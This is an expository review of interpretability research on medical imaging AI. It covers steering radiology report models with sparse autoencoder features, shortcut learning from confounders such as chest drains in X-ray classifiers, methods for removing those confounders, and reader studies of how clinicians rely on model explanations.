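Steering a report-writing model doesn't require an image generator, because the output is text. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid and colleagues multiplied a feature's direction by 10 and added it to MAIRA-2's middle layer at every position of the input and the report. They also subtracted it to see whether the concept would disappear. They chose 10 after trying multipliers from 1 to 100, because it changed the reports noticeably but kept them similar to normal ones.

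The researchers steered 67 features on 7,906 studies. They deliberately looked for the best case, so nearly all the features had names that predicted their activity well. They also added some that were often active because early results suggested that these were easier to steer. GPT-4o compared each steered report with the original and gave one score for changes related to the feature's name and another for all other changes. A score above 0.1 counted as a change.

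Even in this best case, steering rarely made only the intended change. Steering the most successful feature did so in 11.3% of reports. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change at all, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. For the features named after rib fractures, scoliosis and telephone calls, more than half of the reports had unintended changes, and almost none had the intended one.

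| Feature, paraphrased | Effect of adding it to one report |
|---|---|
| Clear lungs with no abnormality | Replaced an opacity suspicious for pneumonia with clear lungs |
| Pleural effusion | Added a small effusion and possible atelectasis |
| Pacemaker leads | Added a pacemaker, left out a venous port, and placed the tip of a feeding tube in the heart |
| Findings reported by telephone | Added a pneumothorax and a second effusion |
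| Scoliosis | Added calcified lymph nodes, sarcoidosis and surgical wires, but no scoliosis |

The edit in the first row counted as a complete success, and its feature was the one that reached 11.3%. The feature's name covers most of what a normal report contains, so almost any change towards normal matches it. The edit still removed a finding that might have needed treatment. The last row shows that a good name does not guarantee control, since the scoliosis feature had a naming score of 0.90. Bouzid and colleagues found no strong association between naming scores and successful steering.

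They offer several possible explanations for the poor results:

- The autoencoder may not have separated the concepts properly, because of splitting, absorption or composition.
- MAIRA-2 may represent some concepts in a way that a single direction cannot capture.
- The steering may be too crude, since it adds the same amount at every position in the text.
- The scoring may miss successes. If a report already describes effusions on both sides, adding the effusion feature should change nothing.

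The last explanation probably accounts for some of the 35%. Scoring may also exaggerate the side effects, because GPT-4o counted extra description as unintended when the original report said only that there had been no significant change and the steered one described the heart and lungs in detail. But this does not easily explain an invented pneumothorax.

Features that were active more often in the data were somewhat easier to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.40 among 50 features. Bouzid and colleagues suggest that the model learns frequent concepts better. If so, steering will be least informative for rare findings. Features that responded to a positive push also tended to respond to a negative one (correlation 0.90), so the successes do not seem to be due to chance.

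These figures count reports with any change and ignore the changes' relative sizes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* uses a measure that would help here, ablation specificity, which divides the effect that removing a feature has on its target by the effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 means removing the feature does general damage, and a high ratio means the feature controls its target specifically.

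### Choosing features by their effects

Bouzid and colleagues chose features mainly by name and then tested their effects. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) started with the effects. They wanted to reduce errors in reports generated by RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne without retraining the models.

The researchers trained Top-K autoencoders with 32,768 features on several layers of each model. At each of four layers, they picked about 500 features whose activity differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They then removed each feature in turn, had the model rewrite 100 reports, and counted the errors with GREEN, a language model that compares a report with the radiologist's. The final method switches off features whose removal had reduced errors and doubles the activity of those whose removal had increased them.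 To avoid introducing the autoencoder's reconstruction error, it adds only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the model's internal state.

On 3,314 test images, the GREEN score rose for all three models, from 27.7 to 28.8 for RadVLM, from 28.5 to 31.4 for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3 to 24.9 for CheXOne. But RadVLM also made more errors in total.

| Error in RadVLM's reports | Before steering | After steering | Change |
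|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| False or missing comparison | 265 | 202 | −63 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

The GREEN score could rise even if steering added errors, because it is the number of matched findings divided by matched findings plus errors. For example, a report with two matched findings and four errors scores 2/6 = 0.33. If steering recovers one missing finding and adds two false ones, the report has three matched findings and five errors, and it scores 3/8 = 0.38. At a score of 0.28, close to RadVLM's, one recovered finding can offset up to three false ones.

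Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the result as more complete reporting with some repetition, and point out that other measures of report quality also rose. In reports written without steering, they found that the relevant features were active on repeated phrases and standard wording for normal films. Because those reports were not steered, this is indirect evidence about the 1,112 extra false findings. A radiologist would need to read those findings to tell whether they were harmless. The trade-off was better on IU-Xray, a separate collection, where the same features reduced missing findings by 850 and total errors by 713.

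This study gives stronger evidence that sparse features affect reports than that they represent clinical findings. The researchers identify each feature by its effect on errors rather than by a clinical name. Removing one feature added 0.37 missing findings per report but reduced wrong locations by 0.08.

Some of these effects may also be noise or general damage. One of the largest effects among 500 features was 0.08, or eight errors in 100 reports. In one layer, removing a feature increased false findings for 494 of the 500 features. It seems unlikely that nearly all of them specifically prevent false findings. Any disturbance to that layer might have the same effect, or the unedited reports, which served as the comparison for every feature, might have contained unusually few false findings by chance. Removing random directions of similar size would help distinguish these possibilities.

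### Side effects that fit the finding

An unintended change may be medically reasonable. Fluid around a lung can compress it, so pleural effusion and atelectasis often occur together. When Bouzid and colleagues added the effusion feature to a report without an effusion, the new report also mentioned atelectasis, and GPT-4o classified this as a side effect. A radiologist might find the report less believable if it described the fluid but no effect on the lung.

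Researchers can estimate how large a side effect to expect from steering. Suppose a model mentions atelectasis in 20% of its reports without an effusion and 50% of those with one. Researchers then steer the model to add an effusion to 100 reports that had none. If the feature represents only effusion, and the model writes the rest of each report to match, the number that mention atelectasis should rise from about 20 to at most about 50. If it rises to 80, the feature probably also carries information about atelectasis.

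The figure of 50 is an upper limit because the fluid does not cause all the extra atelectasis. Some of it occurs because patients confined to bed are more likely to have both conditions, and adding fluid to a film should not add that portion. Radiologists could decide before the experiment which changes should follow from a finding. For example, they could accept atelectasis next to a new effusion but not a new pacemaker.

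Bouzid and colleagues attribute some side effects of steering MAIRA-2 to real clinical correlations but say that most have no such explanation. Even a side effect that fits the added finding is still false for the patient, because steering changes the report but not the radiograph.

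## Factors that track shortcuts and confounders

Steering and image editing can show that a model uses a factor, but not that the factor is a good reason for a diagnosis. A classifier may score pneumothorax by detecting chest drains. A radiologist would agree that the drain is there, but a doctor inserted it to treat a pneumothorax that had already been found.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset without being evidence of the disease. A confounder is a variable, such as the hospital or the patient's position, that is related to both the image and the label. Classifiers often use confounders as shortcuts. Müller and Berens (2026) note in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* that researchers use both terms, and several others, for the same problem.

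### How a confounder becomes a factor

A confounder is likely to become a factor if it varies a lot between films, is easy to see and predicts the label. A chest drain has all three properties. It is a long, bright line that is either present or absent, while the edge of a collapsed lung is a thin line that may be barely visible on a small image.

Each way of learning factors tends to favour factors that track chest drains. Image autoencoders do so because a drain changes many pixels, and sparse autoencoders because most patients don't have one. Training on reports does so because radiologists mention devices fairly consistently, and CLAP because the distribution of drains varies with the label.

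A classifier that weights the evidence correctly will also rely more on the clearer cue. Suppose that 80% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, compared with 5% of other patients, and that a network always detects it. Suppose also that the network detects the edge of the lung in 40% of patients with a pneumothorax and wrongly detects one in 10% of the others. If the two cues are independent within each group, each multiplies the odds of a pneumothorax by the number in this table.

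| Cue | If present | If absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | 0.80/0.05 = 16 | 0.20/0.95 = 0.21 |
| Edge of the lung | 0.40/0.10 = 4 | 0.60/0.90 = 0.67 |

If 10% of patients have a pneumothorax, the odds start at 1/9. For an untreated patient whose lung edge is visible, they become 1/9 × 4 × 0.21 = 0.094, a probability of 9%, which is slightly lower than the 10% for a patient about whom nothing is known. For a patient with a drain and no visible lung edge, the odds are 1/9 × 16 × 0.67 = 1.19, a probability of 54%. These probabilities are correct for this hospital, so more training data from it would not change them, but the classifier is least useful for patients whose pneumothorax nobody has found yet.

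### Shortcuts in earlier chest X-ray classifiers

Researchers found shortcuts in ordinary classifiers before anyone looked for them in learned factors. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 radiographs from three institutions, including all of ChestX-ray14. They trained pneumonia classifiers on different combinations of hospitals, then tested them on new radiographs from the same hospitals and from others. According to the summary in *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025), the networks had learned to predict the hospital system because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

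The hospital where an X-ray was taken can be a very strong cue. Only 1.3% of ChestX-ray14 images have the pneumonia label. If researchers pooled them with images from a hospital where the rate was 30%, a network that recognised the hospital could raise its estimate from 1.3% to 30% without using any evidence from the lungs. Pooling data from many hospitals is a common way to make a model more general, but Müller and Berens warn that it can create strong correlations of this kind even in very large datasets.

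Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied chest drains in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Hidden stratification means that a label covers subgroups on which a model performs very differently. Most X-rays in the pneumothorax class showed a drain, and the classifier did far worse on those without one than its overall score suggested. The patients without a drain were also the ones at greatest risk, since those with a drain were already being treated.

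*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later reported the same pattern more widely. Classifiers trained on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert were consistently more confident of a pneumothorax when the X-ray showed a chest drain, both in men and women and in patients with and without a pneumothorax. The last comparison is the most informative because, among patients who all have a pneumothorax or all lack one, the presence of the disease cannot explain the higher confidence, although its severity might.

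COVID-19 datasets had an even stronger confounder. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a widely used collection in which almost all the positive films came from a single source, while the negative films came from other hospitals and periods. According to Müller and Berens, models trained on this collection relied on left and right markers, annotations and patterns at the image border. DeGrave and colleagues also found that selecting the data carefully could improve results at new hospitals, even when it left fewer films for training.

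*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) describes a more demanding test. The researchers trained models on a national British dataset and tested them on films from a hospital trust in Leeds and from a Spanish hospital. They knew which of some Leeds patients had another kind of pneumonia, so in one version of the test they counted patients with any pneumonia as positive, not only those with COVID-19. Comparing a model's scores under the two definitions helps show whether it detects COVID-19 in particular or pneumonia in general.

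A confounder may also be invisible to radiologists. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) found that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, but found no simple visible cue that explained this ability. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) notes that models also estimate age, sex and body size accurately, which biases their predictions when a disease is more common in some groups. A factor that tracked race would be very hard to name by the usual procedure of comparing films with high and low values, because a person might see no difference between them. If most of the films with high values also showed an enlarged heart, the person could reasonably but wrongly name the factor "enlarged heart".

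### Real findings that are the wrong evidence

Radiologists report chest drains, unlike border patterns or hospital markers. A factor that tracks drains therefore matches a clinical finding and can pass every test of naming, agreement, location and intervention. But it is still a shortcut if a classifier uses it to predict pneumothorax.

| What the factor tracks | Would a radiologist report it? | Is it evidence of an untreated pneumothorax? |
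|---|---|---|
| Edge of the collapsed lung | Yes | Yes |
| Chest drain | Yes | No |
| One hospital's side marker | No | No |

A factor that tracks chest drains is a shortcut when a classifier uses it to predict pneumothorax, but it would be good evidence for CheXpert's "support devices" label. Whether a factor is a shortcut therefore depends on what the classifier uses it for, which its name alone doesn't show. An explanation that lists "chest drain" as the main reason for a pneumothorax score is accurate and easy to understand, and it gives a doctor a good reason to ignore the score. The danger is greater if somebody has named the factor "pneumothorax", because the explanation then looks like independent support for the diagnosis.

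Pacemakers are a less clear case. Pahde and colleagues note that pacemakers are more common in CheXpert on films with cardiomegaly than on films of healthy patients. A pacemaker is a sign of heart disease, so it does make an enlarged heart more likely. But cardiomegaly refers to the width of the heart, which is visible on the film. A classifier that relies on the pacemaker will overestimate the probability of cardiomegaly in patients with a pacemaker and a normal-sized heart, and underestimate it in those with a large heart and no pacemaker.

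One disease can also serve as a shortcut for another. Cooke and colleagues tested this with RoentMod, an image editor that adds a requested finding to an existing radiograph. They took MIMIC-CXR films without abnormalities, made six versions of each with a different finding added, and ran four existing models on them. Every model's scores changed for findings they had not requested. In one model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. They suggest that the models have partly learned to recognise sick patients in general.

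Some of these changes may be correct, because the editor sometimes added more than one finding. Two radiology readers assessed 400 edited films each. They judged 93% of the films realistic and, for the six findings used in the test, saw the requested finding in 89–99% of cases. However, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35–50% of the films for most other requests, and in 92% of those with added pulmonary oedema. A higher cardiomegaly score for those films may therefore be accurate. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use the readers' counts as a guide to how often findings should occur together. The extra findings do not as easily explain why adding oedema changed the score for hernia.

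### Finding shortcuts with learned factors

Factors can help to find shortcuts because they give people something to inspect other than a single disease score. In 2023, Han, Žigutytė and colleagues, in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining*, introduced DiffChest, which displays a classifier's evidence by redrawing the patient's film:

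1. An encoder summarises each film as 512 numbers, and a diffusion model learns to redraw the film from them. This stage used 497,215 radiographs from the United States and Spain, without any labels.
2. A logistic regression learns to predict diagnoses from the 512 numbers, using 18,489 films that clinicians had labelled.
3. To explain a diagnosis, the system shifts the 512 numbers in the direction that most increases its probability, and the diffusion model draws the result.

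The classifier is linear, so the direction in the third step depends only on its weights for that diagnosis. If the weights respond to catheters, a catheter should appear in the new image. A radiologist examining such images found wires from heart surgery, drainage tubes, catheters and device wiring, as well as other diseases.

Three radiologists then looked for the same things on 303 real films with various diagnoses. The table gives the share of films with at least one confounder related to treatment, such as a catheter, or to the patient's physiology, such as congested lungs alongside an enlarged heart.

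| Diagnosis | Treatment-related | Physiology-related |
|---|---|---|
| Heart insufficiency | 82.2% | not assessed |
| Pleural effusion | 42.2% | 66.7% |
| Lung metastasis | 21.1% | 37.8% |
| Pneumothorax | 16.7% | not assessed |
| Cardiomegaly | 13.3% | 58.9% |

The radiologists agreed well about treatment-related confounders, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more readers) of at least 0.73, but kappa was as low as 0.36 for physiology-related ones. The study confirms that the confounders DiffChest draws do accompany these diagnoses. But all the films had the relevant diagnosis, so the percentages do not show that the confounders are less common in patients without it, which they must be to work as shortcuts. Some of the catheters may also come from the image generator rather than the classifier.

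The figure for pneumothorax is low compared with Oakden-Rayner's sample from ChestX-ray14, in which 80% of films showed drains. There were only 30 films, and the radiologists checked only for confounders that DiffChest had already drawn. Still, hospitals probably differ in how often they X-ray patients before inserting a drain, so the strength of a shortcut may vary between datasets.

Visual concept ranking starts from words instead of images. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, designed it for general models that answer questions about images. A separate image-text model first scores how well each image matches each of thousands of English words. For each word, a linear regression then finds the direction in the tested model's internal representation that best predicts those scores. Finally, the method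 measures how much a small movement in that direction changes the model's answer, and repeats the analysis on resampled images to exclude chance results.

Janizek and colleagues used 400 CheXpert films, half normal and half abnormal, and about 10,000 words. They asked OpenFlamingo-4B, a general model, whether each film was normal. One of the most influential concepts was "wiring", and the films that matched it best showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut, since wires show that a doctor thought the patient was ill. Pacemakers make the case a little ambiguous because they are themselves a departure from the normal appearance, but reliance on monitor leads is harder to defend.

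The method has the advantage of examining the model's internal calculations. A simpler audit would check which visible features correlate with the model's answers, but these correlations can be misleading. Suppose a model detects pneumonia only from opacities in the lungs, and the auditor's hospital puts a particular marker on most of its pneumonia films. The model's answers will correlate with the marker even though the model does not use the marker. Janizek and colleagues reproduced this situation with artificial images by reversing a correlation between training and testing. Their method identified the direction of the misleading feature's effect in 92% of trials, compared with 18% for the simpler audit.

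The method did not work for features defined by position, such as left or right, which matter on a chest film. The words can also be wrong. In photographs of skin, "tattoo" turned out to mean the ink dermatologists use to mark biopsy sites. The researchers confirmed that shortcut by adding ink-coloured dots to images and measuring the effect. They did not report a similar test for wiring, so the chest X-ray result is a plausible hypothesis about one general model.

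Fel and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether sparse features can reveal shortcuts, because they knew which shortcut was present. In their 1,152 training films, the presence of a drain matched the pneumothorax label exactly. To judge each Rad-DINO feature, the language model was given five films with the feature's most active areas highlighted, but no drain labels.

The audit used a language model to list 24 features for tubes or lines and 38 for misleading cues in general. The two lists came from different instructions, and only the instructions for the first list mentioned drains. Eighteen features were on both lists, so the model found three-quarters of the tube features without being told what to look for. No radiologist checked the lists, so it is unclear how many of the flagged features were false alarms or how many shortcuts the audit missed.

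### Correcting a known shortcut

The simplest correction is to rebalance the training data. If most patients with effusions in a dataset are men, researchers can show the network films of women with effusions and men without them more often, so that sex no longer predicts the label.

Disentanglement methods change the network instead. The encoder produces two groups of numbers, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and training minimises

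classification error for both + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures the statistical dependence between the groups and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One choice for D is mutual information, which is zero only when the groups are independent. An additional network has to estimate it. Another is distance correlation, which checks whether patients who are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂.

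Müller and Berens compared these methods on pleural effusion in CheXpert, with sex as the confounder. They selected training X-rays so that 95% showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. They then tested the networks on the standard test set and on a set in which the correlation was reversed. They also checked whether the disease numbers, z₁, still contained information about sex by trying to predict sex from them on X-rays where sex and effusion were unrelated. The ideal accuracy for that prediction is 50%, the same as guessing.

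| Method | AUROC, standard films | AUROC, reversed films | Sex predicted from z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

(Adversarial training uses a single group of numbers and penalises the encoder if a second classifier can predict sex from it.)

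After ordinary training, the numbers meant to describe effusion predicted the patient's sex more accurately than effusion itself, which they predicted with 68% accuracy. This was hard to tell from the network's AUROC of 0.79 on the standard test. The network did make some use of the fluid, since one that used only sex would have scored about 0.05 on the films where the link between sex and effusion was reversed.

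Rebalancing alone did almost as well as the best combinations on AUROC, and the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. The last column matters more for explanations, because a rebalanced network predicts effusion well but its effusion numbers still contain a good deal of information about sex. Someone who inspected those numbers as factors could misread them.

Distance correlation may need rebalancing because its two goals, accurate predictions and independence between them, otherwise conflict. If effusion and sex go together in 95% of the training films, accurate predictions of both will be related, so penalizing that dependence makes them less accurate. This cannot be the full explanation, because the mutual-information method worked without rebalancing, although it took 52 minutes to train instead of three.

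Patients usually differ in more than one way. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) extended the mutual-information method to several confounders in *MIMM-X*. In one CheXpert experiment, they linked effusion to both sex and age in 90% of the training films. The table gives the accuracy for effusion.

| Method | Same correlations as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
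| Ordinary training | 82.6% | 64.0% | 42.6% |
| Correcting one confounder only | 87.2% | 71.4% | 51.0% |
| Rebalancing | 77.7% | 76.4% | 70.3% |
| MIMM-X | 86.3% | 76.5% | 70.4% |

MIMM-X and rebalancing perform almost equally well on the last two tests. Fay and colleagues argue that MIMM-X is preferable because it does not require a larger, resampled training set. But by their own criterion, a network that avoids the shortcut should perform equally well under all three conditions. The accuracy of MIMM-X fell by 16 percentage points between the first and the last, compared with 7 for rebalancing, so some reliance on sex or age probably remains. The row for correcting one confounder averages the results of two models, one that handled only sex and one that handled only age. Those models did no better than guessing on the reversed films.

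A third approach leaves the embedding unchanged and penalizes the classifier for using part of it. If a linear classifier has weights w, and v is the direction that represents drains in the embedding, researchers can add λ(w·v)² to the training loss. This pushes w·v, the effect of the drain direction on the score, towards zero. The embedding still contains information about drains, which other tasks can use.

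Fel and colleagues tried this on their pneumothorax data. They judged each classifier by its lowest accuracy across four patient groups, defined by whether patients had a pneumothorax and whether they had a drain. Ordinary training reached 33.3%, and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. Penalising a drain direction computed from drain labels closed most of that gap. They also penalised a set of up to eight directions built from the features that the language model had flagged. This matched or exceeded 56.0% in several cases, perhaps because drains vary in position or because the directions included other shortcuts.

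This result is promising for correcting shortcuts that nobody has labelled, but the method still relied partly on labels. Fel and colleagues used drain labels to balance the 600 films from which they computed the directions, and to choose the settings. Each test group had only 25 films, so one film changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. An accuracy of 56% is also poor for a yes-or-no question, and removing the shortcut does not make the edge of the lung easier to see.

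Pahde and colleagues planted a shortcut in CheXpert by brightening some of the films with cardiomegaly. The trained network's accuracy was 0.81 on unaltered films but 0.44 when they brightened films both with and without cardiomegaly. Retraining the network with a penalty on its use of a direction for brightness gave an accuracy of 0.82 on unaltered films and 0.79 on brightened ones. Removing the direction from the embedding without retraining gave 0.76 on brightened films but lowered accuracy on unaltered ones to 0.72. They attribute losses of this kind to valid information that shares the direction with the artefact.

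Researchers can also add films that break the correlation. Cooke and colleagues trained a classifier on real ChestX-ray14 films and on copies that RoentMod had edited to add one finding each. AUROC was 3–19% higher than with real films alone on new films from ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR, and 1–11% higher for five of six findings on films from other hospitals. The classifier's scores also changed less when an unrelated finding appeared. But the edited films each had only one added finding, and the classifier now tended to underestimate one finding when another was present. This new shortcut runs in the opposite direction and would affect the sickest patients most.

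### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Most of these corrections require someone to identify the confounder first. Rebalancing by sex requires knowing each patient's sex. Disentanglement requires a label to train z₂, a penalty requires a direction to penalize, and an image editor requires a request specifying the change. Fay and colleagues list the need to identify confounders in advance as a limitation of MIMM-X and leave automatic discovery to future work.

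Naming more confounders helps only up to a point. With one disease label and k yes-or-no confounders, there are 2^(k+1) groups to balance. Ten confounders give 2,048 groups, many of which would contain few or no films because some combinations are rare. But leaving a confounder out can do harm, as happened with the models that corrected only sex or only age. DeGrave and colleagues warned that a network may have several shortcuts available and can switch to another when researchers remove the first.

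Learned factors do not depend on a list, but a given artefact may not have a factor of its own. Pahde and colleagues point out that when a method splits a network's activity into directions without labels, the directions reflect statistical patterns, and none of them has to match the artefact that someone is looking for.

An artefact may not appear as its own factor for several reasons. It may be too faint to improve the reconstruction much, so an autoencoder ignores it. It may always occur with something else, in which case one factor can represent both. Fel and colleagues partly avoided this problem by computing features for small patches of the film, since a drain and the edge of the lung are usually in different places. An artefact may also be spread over many factors, none of which looks suspicious. Pahde and colleagues knew their brightness artefact was present, but could not see it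 clearly when they grouped neurons by how the network used them. They detected it easily when they grouped the heat maps of individual films instead.

An artefact can also affect a model without leaving a clear trace in its embedding. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) discusses methods that compare embeddings to find groups of similar films on which a classifier makes many errors. Training tends to make networks discard differences in how the films were made, so films with the same acquisition problem may not be close together in the embedding, even though the problem still causes errors.

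So if a list of factors doesn't include a chest drain or a hospital marker, that is only weak evidence that a classifier ignores them. With a sparse autoencoder and a linear classifier, researchers can at least check the part of the embedding that the features fail to reconstruct. If that remainder still predicts the disease label on new films, it contains something predictive that has no feature of its own. It may be a faint finding or a shortcut, and researchers can't tell which from this check.

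## What clinicians need before relying on factor explanations

An explanation can show that a score depends on a shortcut such as a chest drain, but experiments suggest that doctors often miss such warnings. Researchers have mostly tested heat maps, example images and text rather than learned factors, so the evidence about factors is indirect.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) on whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest radiograph, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without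 AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the image.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

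The explanations revealed the bias. In patients over 80, for example, they pointed to low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. With the biased model, clinicians who saw the explanations were about 2.3 points more accurate than clinicians who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left them less accurate than they were without AI.

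*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the fall of 9.1 points while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive. But accuracy fell further without explanations, so the experiment shows that the explanations failed to protect clinicians, not that they did harm. A correctly named factor might have worked better than a heat map, because it would show that the model is responding to bone density, which a bright patch over a rib does not.

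Another experiment, in 2022, compared two kinds of explanation for chest radiographs. The participants were 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training. One group saw boxes around the relevant parts of the film, and the other saw a typical film of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's. The second kind of explanation resembles illustrating a factor with the images that activate it most. Each physician read eight films, six with correct advice and two with incorrect.

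| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical film |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes were better than the other kind of explanation when the advice was correct. The small difference for incorrect advice could easily be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with the advice more quickly when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong, although they did not rate that advice as significantly more useful. Radiologists had written the advice and explanations by hand to imitate a good AI system. Because every group received an explanation, the experiment cannot show whether either kind is better than none.

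*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) did include such a comparison. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays. A model suggested one finding for each X-ray, and 70% of its suggestions were correct. Participants saw the suggestion alone, with a heat map, with a short text, or with both. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

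The explanations made no significant difference on average across all films. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants still liked text best, and they thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

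When the model's suggestion was wrong but the explanation contained relatively accurate information, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the model than when they saw no explanation. Factors have the same problem. Even if a factor detects opacities perfectly and is correctly named, a doctor who sees "opacity" listed as the reason for a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia may find the diagnosis more convincing.

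### Trust and justified reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a model, while reliance is what a person does with its predictions. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines appropriate reliance as relying on the model when it is more accurate than the person and not relying on it when it is less accurate. An explanation should therefore help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, not just make them more willing to accept every prediction.

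Average accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose that a model predicts whether a finding is present and is right on a share p of films. A doctor accepts right predictions with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The doctor's accuracy is

pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

The table compares two imaginary explanations. The first makes the doctor accept everything more often, and the second helps the doctor to spot errors.

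| Explanation | a | b | Accuracy if p = 0.8 | Accuracy if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Raises trust | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Exposes errors | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

In a study where the model is right on 80% of films, the two explanations look almost equally good. In a group of patients where it is right on only 40%, perhaps those with an untreated pneumothorax, the first explanation lowers accuracy and the second raises it by 11 points. A study should therefore report a and b separately and include enough wrong predictions to estimate b.

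In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, and two found mixed results or no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed 86% of the deliberately wrong predictions. The reviewers rated about 60% of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because so few clinicians took part.

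Higher confidence is not evidence of better decisions. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics became significantly more confident with an interpretable system, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate. The paper presents clinicians' ability to separate their confidence from the model's accuracy as a benefit. It would be one if they had learned which predictions to doubt, but the overall figures do not show that they had.

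The reference standard also affects these measurements. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) scored 51 people's reliance against a dataset's original labels and found over-reliance in 15.6% of trials. Excluding images that an independent radiologist reading had shown to be ambiguous reduced the rate to 11.4%, and correcting the remaining labels reduced it to 7.8%. About half of the apparent over-reliance therefore came from ambiguous images and incorrect labels.

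### Reader studies of newer explanations

The experiment by Nicolson and colleagues comes closest to testing learned factors. Their model estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image by comparing parts of the image with prototypes, which are parts of training images that the model had selected without concept labels. Nine sonographers and a doctor estimated the age in 65 images, first on their own, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the prototypes and heat maps too.

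| Stage | Average error | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days | – |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days | 65.8% |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days | 69.2% |

The estimates helped a lot, but neither improvement from the explanations was statistically significant. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Some participants did worse with explanations, and age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. The model's error was only 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying its estimates. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, found no other reader study in which clinicians used such explanations.

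Explanations in clinical terms have done somewhat better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Explanations in dermatological terms raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI that gave no explanation. Ud Din and colleagues found six studies of concept-based explanations and consider the results promising. In one of them, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found explanations of obstetric ultrasound useful in 72.4% of cases, though this doesn't show that the explanations improved their decisions.

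The largest benefit comes from language models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases with CT or MRI images. Those who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

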